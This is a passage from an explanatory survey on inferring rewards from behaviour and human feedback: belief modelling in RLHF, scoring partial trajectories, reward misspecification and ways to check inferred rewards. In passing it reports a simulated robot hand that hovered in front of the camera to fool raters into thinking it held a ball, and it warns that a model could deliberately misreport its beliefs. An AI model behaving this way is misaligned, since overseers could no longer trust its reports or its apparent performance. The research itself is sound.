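Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test and one clearly failed. In the other six, choices didn't clearly move against the reported probability, but there wasn't enough data to show that they always moved with it. The stronger models' reports were useful but incomplete guides to their decisions. An observer who used these reports to infer the models' goals would make some errors, because part of what looked like a preference would come from information about the patient that the models hadn't reported.

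Neither test measures whether a model's beliefs are accurate. A model that wrongly gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of being ill can pass both if it acts on that figure. An observer needs that figure to infer the model's reward, even though it is wrong. But Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

The tests also require the model's reports and choices to vary. If a model reports a 99 per cent chance of illness for every patient and diagnoses them all, its decisions can't contain any information that its reports leave out, and the researcher has no changes in its reports and choices to compare. The model would pass the sufficiency test whether it was almost certain of illness or simply made the same diagnosis every time. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher would have to find or create a case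 that makes the model less sure.

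## Learning rewards from people who are sure how things will turn out

Most of the evidence so far has come from watching what agents do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers instead ask people to judge a machine's behaviour, as they often do. A person compares two samples of behaviour, such as clips of a robot or answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and the developers then train the machine to maximise that reward.

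When a person judges clips of a machine's behavior, the observer has to separate what she believes from what she wants. A clip often ends before the outcome is settled, so she has to guess what would have happened next. When comparing two chess clips, she may prefer the one where the machine takes the queen because she expects it to go on to win. An observer who ignores this expectation may conclude that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

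### Three ways to score an unfinished trajectory

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three models of how people choose between partial trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that stop in some state s_T after T steps. Each model gives every trajectory a score, and the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another equal the difference between their scores.

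Most RLHF systems use the partial return, which is the reward collected during the clip:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Bradley Knox and other researchers proposed the cumulative advantage, which compares each action with the best one available:

Σₜ [Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) − V∗(sₜ)]

Q∗ is the value of taking the action and then behaving optimally, and V∗ is the value of behaving optimally from the start. Each term is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the score measures how much value the machine lost through its decisions.

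Marklund and Van Roy favour the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's own estimate of the reward still to come:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The estimate V can be badly wrong.

In one example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and each step reduces its reward by 1. Trajectory A takes one step left, away from the treasure, and trajectory B takes two steps right, towards it. A person may prefer A if they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

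For example, suppose the robot is in cell 2 of a row of seven cells, and treasure worth 10 is in cell 7. If the grid wrapped, the robot could get from cell 1 to the treasure in one step, so a person who believes it wraps values cell 1 at 10 − 1 = 9. A person who knows the walls are solid values it at 10 − 6 = 4. Both value cell 4 at 7.

| Scoring rule and belief | Score of A | Score of B | Log-odds of A |
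|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either belief | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cumulative advantage, solid walls | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, wraps around | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Bootstrapped return, solid walls | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, wraps around | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Under partial return, both people would choose A, because it is shorter and the rule does not account for where the robot ends up. The other two rules depend on beliefs, and here they predict the same choices. If the person is certain where each step leads, and the clip shows the robot going there, the advantage of a step is r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Summing the advantages cancels every V except the first and the last, which leaves the bootstrapped return minus V(s₀). Both trajectories start in cell 2, so V(s₀) cancels when they are compared.

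### What an observer infers under each rule

Suppose the person who believes in wrapping chooses A with log-odds of 3. An observer who assumes partial return has to explain this choice by the rewards of the three steps shown. If the observer correctly assigns each step right a reward of −1, the step left must have a reward of +1. The observer has mistaken her expectation of treasure for a liking for moving left. The observer also misjudges the person who knows the walls are solid, inferring a reward of −4 for the step left because she prefers B with log-odds of 2.

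An observer who assumes that the person judges by cumulative advantage and knows the real grid infers the second person's reward correctly, but not the first's. The first person thinks the best move from cell 1 is to go left again. In the real grid this only pushes the robot against the wall, so the observer can explain her judgement only by a reward for pushing against it. A machine trained on this reward goes to cell 1 and pushes against the wall forever.

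An observer who assumes bootstrapped return has two unknowns, the reward r and the estimate V, and one comparison can't separate them. But the observer can also show her two trajectories that end in the same cell. Suppose one goes straight from cell 2 to cell 4, and the other steps left first and takes four steps to get there. V(4) cancels, and she prefers the direct route with log-odds of 2. If all steps cost the same, each must cost 1. The choice between A and B then gives

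(−1 + V(1)) − (−2 + V(4)) = 3

so V(1) − V(4) = 2. The observer has learned that she dislikes wasted steps and also that she has high hopes for cell 1, without having to know why.

This method relies on people seeing outcomes. In ordinary IRL, the observer sees only the actions someone chose, possibly by mistake. Here the person reacts to what happened in each clip, including any in which the robot reaches the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may therefore require weaker assumptions here than when the observer estimates both from demonstrations.

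### The theorem and its restriction on beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms. The first is about lotteries over endless trajectories, which are the complete futures the person ultimately cares about. It requires that there be a reward function r such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward as the discount factor approaches 1.

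The second axiom connects these preferences to her judgements of clips. It requires a policy π and dynamics P, which need not be accurate and together describe how she imagines any clip would continue. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the endless future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the second.

According to the theorem, some pair (r, V) expresses all her preferences between partial trajectories through the bootstrapped return, and in any pair that does so, r also expresses her preferences between complete futures. An observer who perfectly fits her choices between partial trajectories therefore can't end up with the wrong reward function, however false her beliefs are.

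The proof has to deal with the fact that endless futures can have infinite total reward. It measures each reward relative to r̄, the average reward per step that she expects in the long run, and the score of a clip becomes

Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̄] + Ṽ(s_T)

where Ṽ is the total of these relative rewards that she expects after the clip. Her beliefs affect r̄ and Ṽ but not r. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change how she ranks endless futures, so the false beliefs do no harm.

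This argument requires r̄ to be a single number, so the theorem assumes that, under π and P, the long-run share of time the machine spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts. In other words, she must believe the effects of any clip eventually wear off.

Suppose instead she is sure that a robot will never earn anything again once it falls into a pit, while a robot outside the pit will earn 1 per step forever. She ranks every clip that ends in the pit below every clip that doesn't. Between two clips that end in the pit, she prefers the one with more good steps before the fall. No r and V can express both preferences, because a reward for good steps would eventually add up to more than any finite penalty for the pit. The theorem therefore excludes people who are certain that some mistakes are permanent, and those mistakes may be the ones they most want a machine to avoid.

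The theorem holds without any assumption about noise, even though choices between sure outcomes normally reveal only a ranking, because a long trajectory can serve as a lottery. If the machine spends three quarters of its time in one state and a quarter in another, comparing this with a trajectory spent entirely in a third state gives the same information as a gamble at those odds. Nobody can watch an endless clip, but a long one gives nearly the same information. With short clips, the observer has to rely on a noise model.

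### Two people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both want a robot to go to the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. That corner has a reward of 1 and every other cell has a reward of 0. Both people expect the robot to have a 90 per cent chance of making progress at each step and otherwise to stay put. One knows that the walls are solid, while the other believes that the grid wraps around and so places a high value on the other corners.

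Each simulated person compared random three-step trajectories, choosing noisily according to the bootstrapped return. The algorithm estimated a reward and a value for every square. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed every pair of trajectories that ended in the same square. After they rescaled the estimated rewards to run from 0 to 1, the typical error fell to 0.1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. The algorithm recovered the shared goal from both people's choices.

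This is a lot of comparisons for a grid with 25 squares. Learning was much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because people's choices reveal less about the clip itself when they care more about what comes next. Using only pairs that ended in the same square made learning faster, especially when the values were large. But both simulated people followed exactly the model that the algorithm assumed, so the test doesn't show that real people judge clips this way.

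A method for inferring rewards can fail if people don't follow the rule it assumes. Marklund and Van Roy work out whether an observer with unlimited data would recover a suitable reward for each combination of the rule a person follows and the rule the observer assumes. They assume the observer knows the real dynamics in the cases where people follow cumulative advantage.

| Rule the person follows | Observer assumes partial return | Observer assumes cumulative advantage | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
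|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are accurate | Only if her beliefs are accurate | Only if her beliefs are accurate |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest choice is to assume that people judge by bootstrapped return, partly because this includes partial return as the case where V is zero everywhere. But no observer in the table can correct the false beliefs of someone who judges by cumulative advantage. Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage give different scores when a clip surprises the person. Suppose the clip shows the robot in cell 1 walking into the wall, and the person believes in wrapping. If she judges by cumulative advantage, she gives the clip full marks because she thinks going left was the right decision. If she judges by bootstrapped return, she counts it as a wasted step because the robot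 stayed where it was. A person's answers therefore help the observer only if she judges the result rather than the decision.

She might also stop believing that the grid wraps, which none of these rules allows. The model keeps her expectations fixed however many clips she watches. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which people learn from the clips.

### Treating means as ends

The bottom left entry in the table matters most in practice, because common RLHF methods assume partial return. Marklund and Van Roy cite experiments from 2017 in which reward functions learned this way appeared to include rewards that people only anticipated. They also show that an observer who makes this assumption can learn almost anything, depending on which clips people see. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another 0.5, but the clip of the worse action ends in a state worth 1 and the clip of the better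 one in a state worth −1. The clips score 1 and −0.5, so people choose the worse action 82 per cent of the time. If this pair comes up often enough, the observer concludes that the worse action is better.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how much damage this does. They imagine an AI assistant whose user, Alice, chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and chooses them because she believes they are healthier, it should look for healthier ice cream.

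Their result doesn't depend on false beliefs. They assume that people know the true value of every state, and that the observer's mistake is to treat some of this value as reward. They say that a learned reward function r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and zero point,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV∗

One might expect this to be harmless, since it rewards a machine for making progress as a person would. Their example shows otherwise. It has three states:

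- Waiting, with a reward of 0. If the machine tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The means, with a reward of −1. The machine can stay here or move on to the end.
- The end, with a large reward M. The machine then goes back to waiting.

With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a full round lasts 17 steps on average (15 waiting, one at the means and one at the end) and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step, which is the best the machine can do. The means has a value of 16.8 and the end has a value of 18.9, both measured relative to waiting. The means has a high value because it is one step from a large reward.

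If the machine receives these values as rewards, a full round earns 16.8 + 18.9 = 35.7, or 2.1 per step, while staying at the means earns 16.8 per step. The machine therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Much less conflation is enough to keep the machine at the means. With these numbers, β need only exceed about 13 per cent. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the machine gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

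Potential shaping also rewards progress, but its additions cancel over a long run, so the machine gains nothing by staying where it is. Under a conflated reward, the machine gets credit for the same progress again at every step.

Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning can produce this error. Suppose people compare single steps that start in the same state. The reward for that state cancels, so their choices depend only on how much reward they expect from the next state onward. An observer who assumes partial return mistakes this expectation for a reward for being in the next state. With unlimited data and enough different comparisons, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value function.

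The example is fragile because the machine can't visit the rewarding state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that is unpleasant but promising. Marklund and colleagues expect many real tasks to share these two features, but they prove the theorem only for this example. They also concede that learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. So the result shows that small errors of this kind can be disastrous, but not how often they are.

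### Beliefs about what the machine can do

To imagine how a clip continues, people need to know how the world works and how the machine will behave. A car that drives perfectly gets home sooner along the edge of a cliff, but one that drives badly should take the inland road. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies people's expectations about the machine's behavior. Its model is cumulative advantage, except that the advantages assume the machine will follow the policy the person expects of it, which may be worse than the optimal one.

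For Dandekar and colleagues, the ideal belief is the one whose resulting choices produce the best trained machine. If training can't produce a perfect driver, people shouldn't judge clips as if it will. Suppose someone's belief about the value of one action differs from the ideal by δ. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the trained machine then loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

in expected return. The proof assumes that people compare single steps without noise, and that the machine stores a separate decision for each state and obeys every preference. Like the bound that Rane and colleagues cite for mistaken dynamics, this one is informative only when the error is small.

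They also simulated a machine crossing a 7 × 7 grid with two cliffs. The rate at which it made random moves varied, and the simulated judge could assume the wrong rate. When the machine made no random moves, an accurate judge led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a judge that assumed half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, an accurate judge led to −7.36, compared with −8.45 for one that assumed none were. The accurate judge did best for three of the four machines tested, but the machine that made random moves 10 per cent of the time did better with a judge that assumed none (3.11) than with an accurate one (1.47).

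Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs by surveying 259 people about a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally on the same route, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

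After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each of the three groups. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, and averaged these for each person. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the one who saw good driving. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

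This is moderate evidence that expectations about a machine affect people's judgements of it. The analysis excluded the 44 per cent of participants who failed the attention checks, then every answer given with less than extreme confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, so this second filter could have created or hidden part of the difference. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing their view of this car. When participants described which skills the car still needed, GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as less favourable, but they would naturally mention a crash they had just watched.

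Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative samples of the machine's current behaviour before they judge it. They warn that a developer could use the same technique to manipulate people by hiding the machine's failures. Correcting beliefs this way is an alternative to modelling them. If the bootstrapped model is right, an observer doesn't need to correct a person's false hopes for the car, because those hopes affect V and not the reward. But a method that trains the machine directly on people's preferences, as the grid experiment did, doesn't separate V from the reward, so it needs people whose beliefs are accurate.

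### Beliefs about what the machine did

People can also be wrong about what happens in the clip itself. In a 2017 case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, because people watching the video thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing people's approval to the behaviour they believed they saw. If they approved because they thought the robot had grasped the ball, the observer should learn that grasping is good and hovering isn't.

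In their model, people care about a list of features. Let λ(ξ, ω) be how much of feature ω the trajectory ξ really has, and b(o, ω) how much of it the person believes is there after seeing o, which may be a video or only part of the record. Let R(ω) be the reward she attaches to the feature. The true return of the trajectory and the score she gives are then

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

score(o) = Σ_ω b(o, ω) · R(ω)

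Lang and Forré first assume that the observer knows the features, λ, b and all the scores, and only has to find R. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a reviewer gives 2 points for code that works and takes off 5 for a security hole.

| Code | Really has | Reviewer believes it has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Works | Works | 2 |
| Second | Works, security hole | Works | 2 |
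| Third | Works, security hole | Works, security hole | −3 |

An observer who sees only the first two pieces of code, and assumes the reviewer spotted everything, concludes that he doesn't mind security holes. An observer who models his beliefs realises that neither score is evidence of how much he minds them. The third piece of code lets this observer work it out, because if working code is worth 2 and the score is −3, the hole must be worth −5. The reviewer is still wrong about the second piece, but his mistake doesn't affect this calculation.

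In general, the observer can recover the return function if and only if every change to R that preserves all the scores also preserves the return of every possible trajectory. If the observer has no prior knowledge of R, the features of every possible trajectory must therefore be a weighted sum of what the person believed about the things she saw. So if a feature varies between trajectories but she is always sure it is absent, its reward stays unknown, much as it does for an outcome that occurs only in events an agent rules out.

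Prior knowledge can supply some of the information missing from a person's scores. In another example, a robot hand on a 2 × 2 grid has to press a button. A person watches from below and can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. A reward for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image would cancel in her scores. Someone who knows that she has no preference between mirror images can rule out such rewards and recover the return function.

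Nobody knows a real person's b exactly, so Lang and Forré show that the observer can use a different model if it is flexible enough to "cover" the true one. For every R in the true model, the covering model must have some reward that produces the same returns and scores. If the scores also leave no ambiguity within the covering model, any reward in it that fits the scores gives the correct return function. But a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the observer may need more varied examples.

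Covering still has to be exact. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate models to future work, and the code example shows why it would matter. Suppose the reviewer saw only half of the problem in the third piece of code and gave it 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. An observer who thinks the reviewer saw the whole problem infers a penalty of 2.5 for a security hole instead of 5. The error is proportionate here, but if the shown examples barely separate two features, a small error in b can cause a large error in R.

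Lang and Forré also sketch a way to build a covering model from large AI models. One model's internal representation of the full trajectory would stand in for λ. For b, the observer would use the same model prompted to imitate a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of it. The observer would fit R to people's scores using the second representation and apply it to the first. Lang and Forré call matching people's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it. They also assume that people give numerical scores. The guarantee may fail if people give comparisons instead, because comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant.

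### When the learner is unsure of the state

The learner may not see everything either. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a learner that has to estimate the hidden state of the world from a series of clues, using a dynamics model learned from data. The learner's beliefs are inexact, but the people providing comparisons are assumed to judge by the rewards that an exact model would predict, apart from Bradley–Terry noise.

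Errors in the learned model could build up, since each estimate of the state depends on the previous one. To prevent this, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the clues that any two states produce. Each is 1 if the current state makes no difference and 0 if some pair of states has no overlap. If α is 0.5, the expected error in the machine's beliefs never exceeds twice the error that one step adds. But if κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6, so any two states must lead to largely the same places. Worlds where actions have nearly certain outcomes usually don't meet this condition.

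They also assume a finite number of states, dynamics and clues of a standard exponential form, and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With N comparisons of trajectories lasting T steps, the error in the estimated weights is, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms, at most about

√d / (ρ√N) + T · B · e · (2 + T · B · m) / (ρ√ζ) + m√ζ

Here e bounds the average error in the machine's beliefs along a trajectory, B is the largest size of the features, and m is the largest size of their weights. The correction ζ keeps the estimate stable, and ρ measures how informative a comparison is in the worst case.

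The first term shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the other two don't. When ζ is set in proportion to e, as the theorem requires for small errors, those two terms are proportional to the square root of e. Halving the error in the machine's beliefs therefore lowers them by only about 30 per cent.

The bound is more useful for showing where errors come from than for predicting their size, because ρ falls exponentially as trajectories get longer. If B · m = 1, then ρ is about 0.1 for a single step and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for ten steps. Keeping the first term the same size would then take around 10¹⁵ times as many comparisons, before counting its other factors. The theorem also assumes that people's labels reflect accurate beliefs, so its guarantee does not apply when a person is confidently wrong, however well the machine tracks the state of the world.

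## Testing the inferred reward and deciding how to act on it

An observer who models an agent's beliefs will get them at least slightly wrong, and some errors do far more damage than others. In the two-door example, if the agent opens door A 88 per cent of the time, then D = 2 / (2q − 1), where D is how much more it likes coffee than tea and q is its probability that the coffee is behind A. If the observer assumes the agent is certain that the coffee is behind A, then q = 1 and D = 2.

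| True belief q | True D | Observer's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | D is 0.2 too low |
| 0.75 | 4 | D is 2 too low |
| 0.55 | 20 | D is 18 too low |
| 0.45 | −20 | Wrong drink |
| 0 | −2 | Wrong drink |

Treating a nearly certain agent as certain has little effect on D. Near q = 1, an error of 0.01 in q changes D by about 0.04, while near q = 0.55 the same error changes D by 3 or more. But if the observer gets the direction of the belief wrong, the sign of D reverses.

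If an agent is confident, the observer should therefore first find out which door it believes the coffee is behind. The observer can learn this from one honest answer to the question "where is the coffee?" but not from any number of further door openings. If the agent is close to undecided, the observer needs to measure q carefully, not just learn which door the agent thinks is more likely, before drawing any conclusion about how strongly it prefers one drink.

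### How far a small error can spread

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously. Whatever the data, and however small an error we allow in the observer's model of a person, the person could behave in a way that stays within that error but makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible.

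In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she likes high numbers or low ones. She picks 0.9, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that she likes high numbers. But suppose people who most strongly like low numbers are a billion times more likely than the noisy-rationality model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still do so less than once in a thousand picks, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet her pick of 0.9 is overwhelming evidence that she likes low numbers.

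Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the odd habit has to sit exactly where the observer happened to look. For their encouraging result they rule such habits out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. The condition comes with a constant c, which is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between rewards. On average over datasets, it then holds that

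squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from those the observer's model would predict for the true reward.

The two-door example satisfies the condition with c of about 0.1 if we know that D is between −2 and 2. Suppose a coffee drinker has D = 2 and belief q = 0.95. An observer who assumes q = 1 infers D = 1.8, so the squared error is 0.04, and the bound is about 0.05. If the coffee drinker is instead certain of A and the observer assumes it is certain of B, the squared error is 16 and the bound is about 30. The theorem holds in both cases, but the second bound is too loose to be of much use.

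For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also bound KL itself, by

2 · |A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ measures the gap between the believed and the assumed dynamics, as in the bound that Rane and colleagues cite. With three actions, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and a noise scale of 1, the bound above is 600Δ. But KL can't exceed about 21 in such a problem, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below about 0.035, which excludes confident mistakes, where Δ is 2.

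Their experiments were more reassuring. In small grid worlds, simulated people overestimated their control over where they moved, so they set off for a distant goal when a closer stopping place was safer. The observer's error about the goal's value grew less than proportionally with the gap between assumed and actual behaviour. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and gave the observer a mixture of imitated and near-optimal play. The larger the share of imitated play, the more accurately the observer inferred where the players were trying to land.

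In each experiment, though, the observer had to infer only one number. The mixtures also moved straight towards the right answer, and nobody improving a model of human beliefs in practice can be so sure that each change brings it closer to the truth.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that an observer who assumes the wrong dynamics has no guarantee of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. The result holds for all the usual choice models, including strict optimality and noisy rationality.

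The inferred reward might still be nearly right, but the observer can't guarantee it, even when the assumed dynamics are close to the ones the agent plans with. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank every policy in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that however close the assumed dynamics are, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are largely unrelated.

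The reason is that the observer can't tell from behaviour how an action's average reward is divided between its possible results. Suppose the observer assumes that an action has two equally likely results, adds K to the reward for the first and subtracts K from the reward for the second. Every value of K fits the behaviour equally well. But if the agent's probability for the first result is really 0.51, the average changes by 0.51K − 0.49K = 0.02K. With K = 1,000, an error of one percentage point in the assumed probability changes the average reward by 20 units.

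An observer can limit K, and therefore this error, by assuming that no reward is very large. Some other mistakes are harmless. For example, a wrong noise scale stretches or shrinks the inferred reward but doesn't change how it ranks policies. A wrong discount factor is as dangerous as wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, find this somewhat surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily.

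Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. The measure places agents with D = 0.01 and D = −0.01 only 0.02 apart, though they want opposite drinks, and places agents with D = 2 and D = 20 far apart, though both want coffee. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both of these limits and warn that relying on their bound where the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference.

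The first two agents in this comparison also show that Skalse and Abate's results can depend on extreme cases. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward, but the proof uses agents that are nearly indifferent between outcomes. An agent with D = 0.01 opens the better door 50.25 per cent of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point makes it appear to prefer tea. Skalse and Abate accept that few agents are like this.

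The disagreement comes largely from how freely the reward can vary. Hong and colleagues tested observers with one unknown number to infer, while Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every transition and consider the worst case. Hong and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring for an observer who knows that someone wants to land and only has to infer where. The Google Maps model, with 360 million parameters, is closer to the setting of Skalse and Abate's theorems.

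### Why good predictions aren't enough

A natural way to check an inferred reward is to see how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. In an essay for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans warn that this can favour the wrong explanation. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with her true goal does worse if small errors about how she pursues it lead to two wrong predictions.

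Scoring the models by likelihood helps only a little. Suppose the first model assigns boring work a probability of 99 per cent every day. Day 100 greatly lowers its likelihood, but it still scores higher than the model with the right goal if that model assigns her actual behaviour a probability below about 94.5 per cent each day.

One could reply that a model with the right goal should also predict details, such as which parts of the task she does first. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they note that in the history of language modelling, models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees, even though linguistic theory describes sentences as trees. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For example, if a short cut to the goal appears, someone who wants the goal will take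 it, while someone who enjoys boring tasks will carry on with them.

A model may predict behaviour accurately in many new situations and still infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse whatever he did. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, but they think a machine that served him should still not offer him cigarettes at random moments. They conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value. They mention proposals to rely instead on the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but say that turning these proposals into safe and practical algorithms is an open problem.

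### Four checks, in order

An observer can catch many mistakes by testing predictions on which rival explanations of the agent's behavior disagree. The order of the tests matters, because an agent with an uncorrected false belief can fail the later ones for reasons unrelated to its reward.

The first check is to correct the agent's belief and predict what it will do next. Suppose tea is behind door A and coffee is behind door B, and an agent keeps opening A. One observer infers that the agent knows where the drinks are and wants tea. Another infers that it wants coffee and wrongly believes the coffee is behind A. We then show the agent what is behind each door. The first observer predicts that it will keep opening A, and the second predicts that it will switch to B. If both observers assume a preference of strength 2, three openings of B in a row raise the odds that the second observer is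 right by a factor of about 400.

If correcting the agent's belief changes its behaviour when the observer predicted no change, the observer attributed the wrong beliefs to the agent and should discard the reward inferred from them. If behaviour stays the same when the observer predicted a change, either the agent likes what it was already getting or it doesn't believe the correction. The observer can test which is true by asking the agent where the coffee is or offering it a bet. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed, which might lead an observer to infer that she likes walks. If she keeps making the trip after learning the opening hours, she probably does like the walk.

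The second check is to predict the agent's choices in a new environment that it understands. The observer has to pick an environment where the remaining explanations imply different choices. The short cut past the boring task is a good test. The toll on the longer road couldn't distinguish the driver's false belief from a liking for that road.

An agent that passes the first check but fails this one may have formed a false belief about the new environment, so the observer should look for that first. The observer may also be wrong about what the agent can do. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if we wrongly think someone can take an action, we may conclude that she dislikes it. If neither explanation fits, the inferred reward probably includes something that was right only under the old dynamics, such as a value placed on a means that no longer leads to its end.

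A sudden rise in the estimated noise suggests that the choice model itself is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes good planning apart from noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it on the last day, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns such a high probability to her not caring.

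The third check is to repeat the inference with every belief the observer can't rule out. For the agent that opens A 88 per cent of the time:

| Beliefs not ruled out | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| q from 0.9 to 1 | D from 2 to 2.5 |
| q from 0.6 to 1 | D from 2 to 10 |
| q from 0.4 to 1 | D of 2 or more, or −10 or less |

In the last row the observer doesn't know which drink the agent prefers, and needs better evidence about the belief.

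A chain of decisions involves too many possible beliefs to try them all. It makes sense to start with beliefs about the outcomes in which the agent has the most at stake, since those distort the inferred reward most. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, modeling the right kind of bias often helped even at the wrong strength, which suggests trying different kinds of mistake before adjusting the size of one. For inferring reward from people's evaluations of AI systems, Lang and Forré propose a more systematic approach. They suggest using a belief model broad enough to cover the true one and checking whether the evaluations still determine the reward.

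The last check is to report every reward that still fits and see whether the same action is best under all of them. If D, the extra reward the agent gets from coffee over tea, is between 2 and 10, a machine that has to bring one of them should bring coffee, whatever the exact value. But if coffee involves a wait that reduces the agent's reward by 3 units, tea is better when D = 2 and coffee is better when D = 10. Reporting only the estimate D = 2 would hide this disagreement. A machine that guards against the worst case would bring tea to avoid losing 1 unit, but might give up a gain of 7.

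If no reward fits, the observer hasn't considered the true explanation and needs to change the choice model or the list of beliefs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and optimising cautiously in case the reward is wrong.

### Whose beliefs to act on

Suppose a machine has passed these checks. It knows that a woman prefers coffee, with D = 2, and that she is certain the coffee is behind A. The coffee is behind B, and the machine is about to open a door for her. One possible rule is to serve her utilities U using the machine's own beliefs P_M, and choose the action a that maximises

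Σₒ P_M(o | a) · U(o)

The machine then opens B and she gets coffee. The alternative is to do what she would approve of, using her beliefs P_H:

Σₒ P_H(o | a) · U(o)

The machine then opens A and she gets tea.

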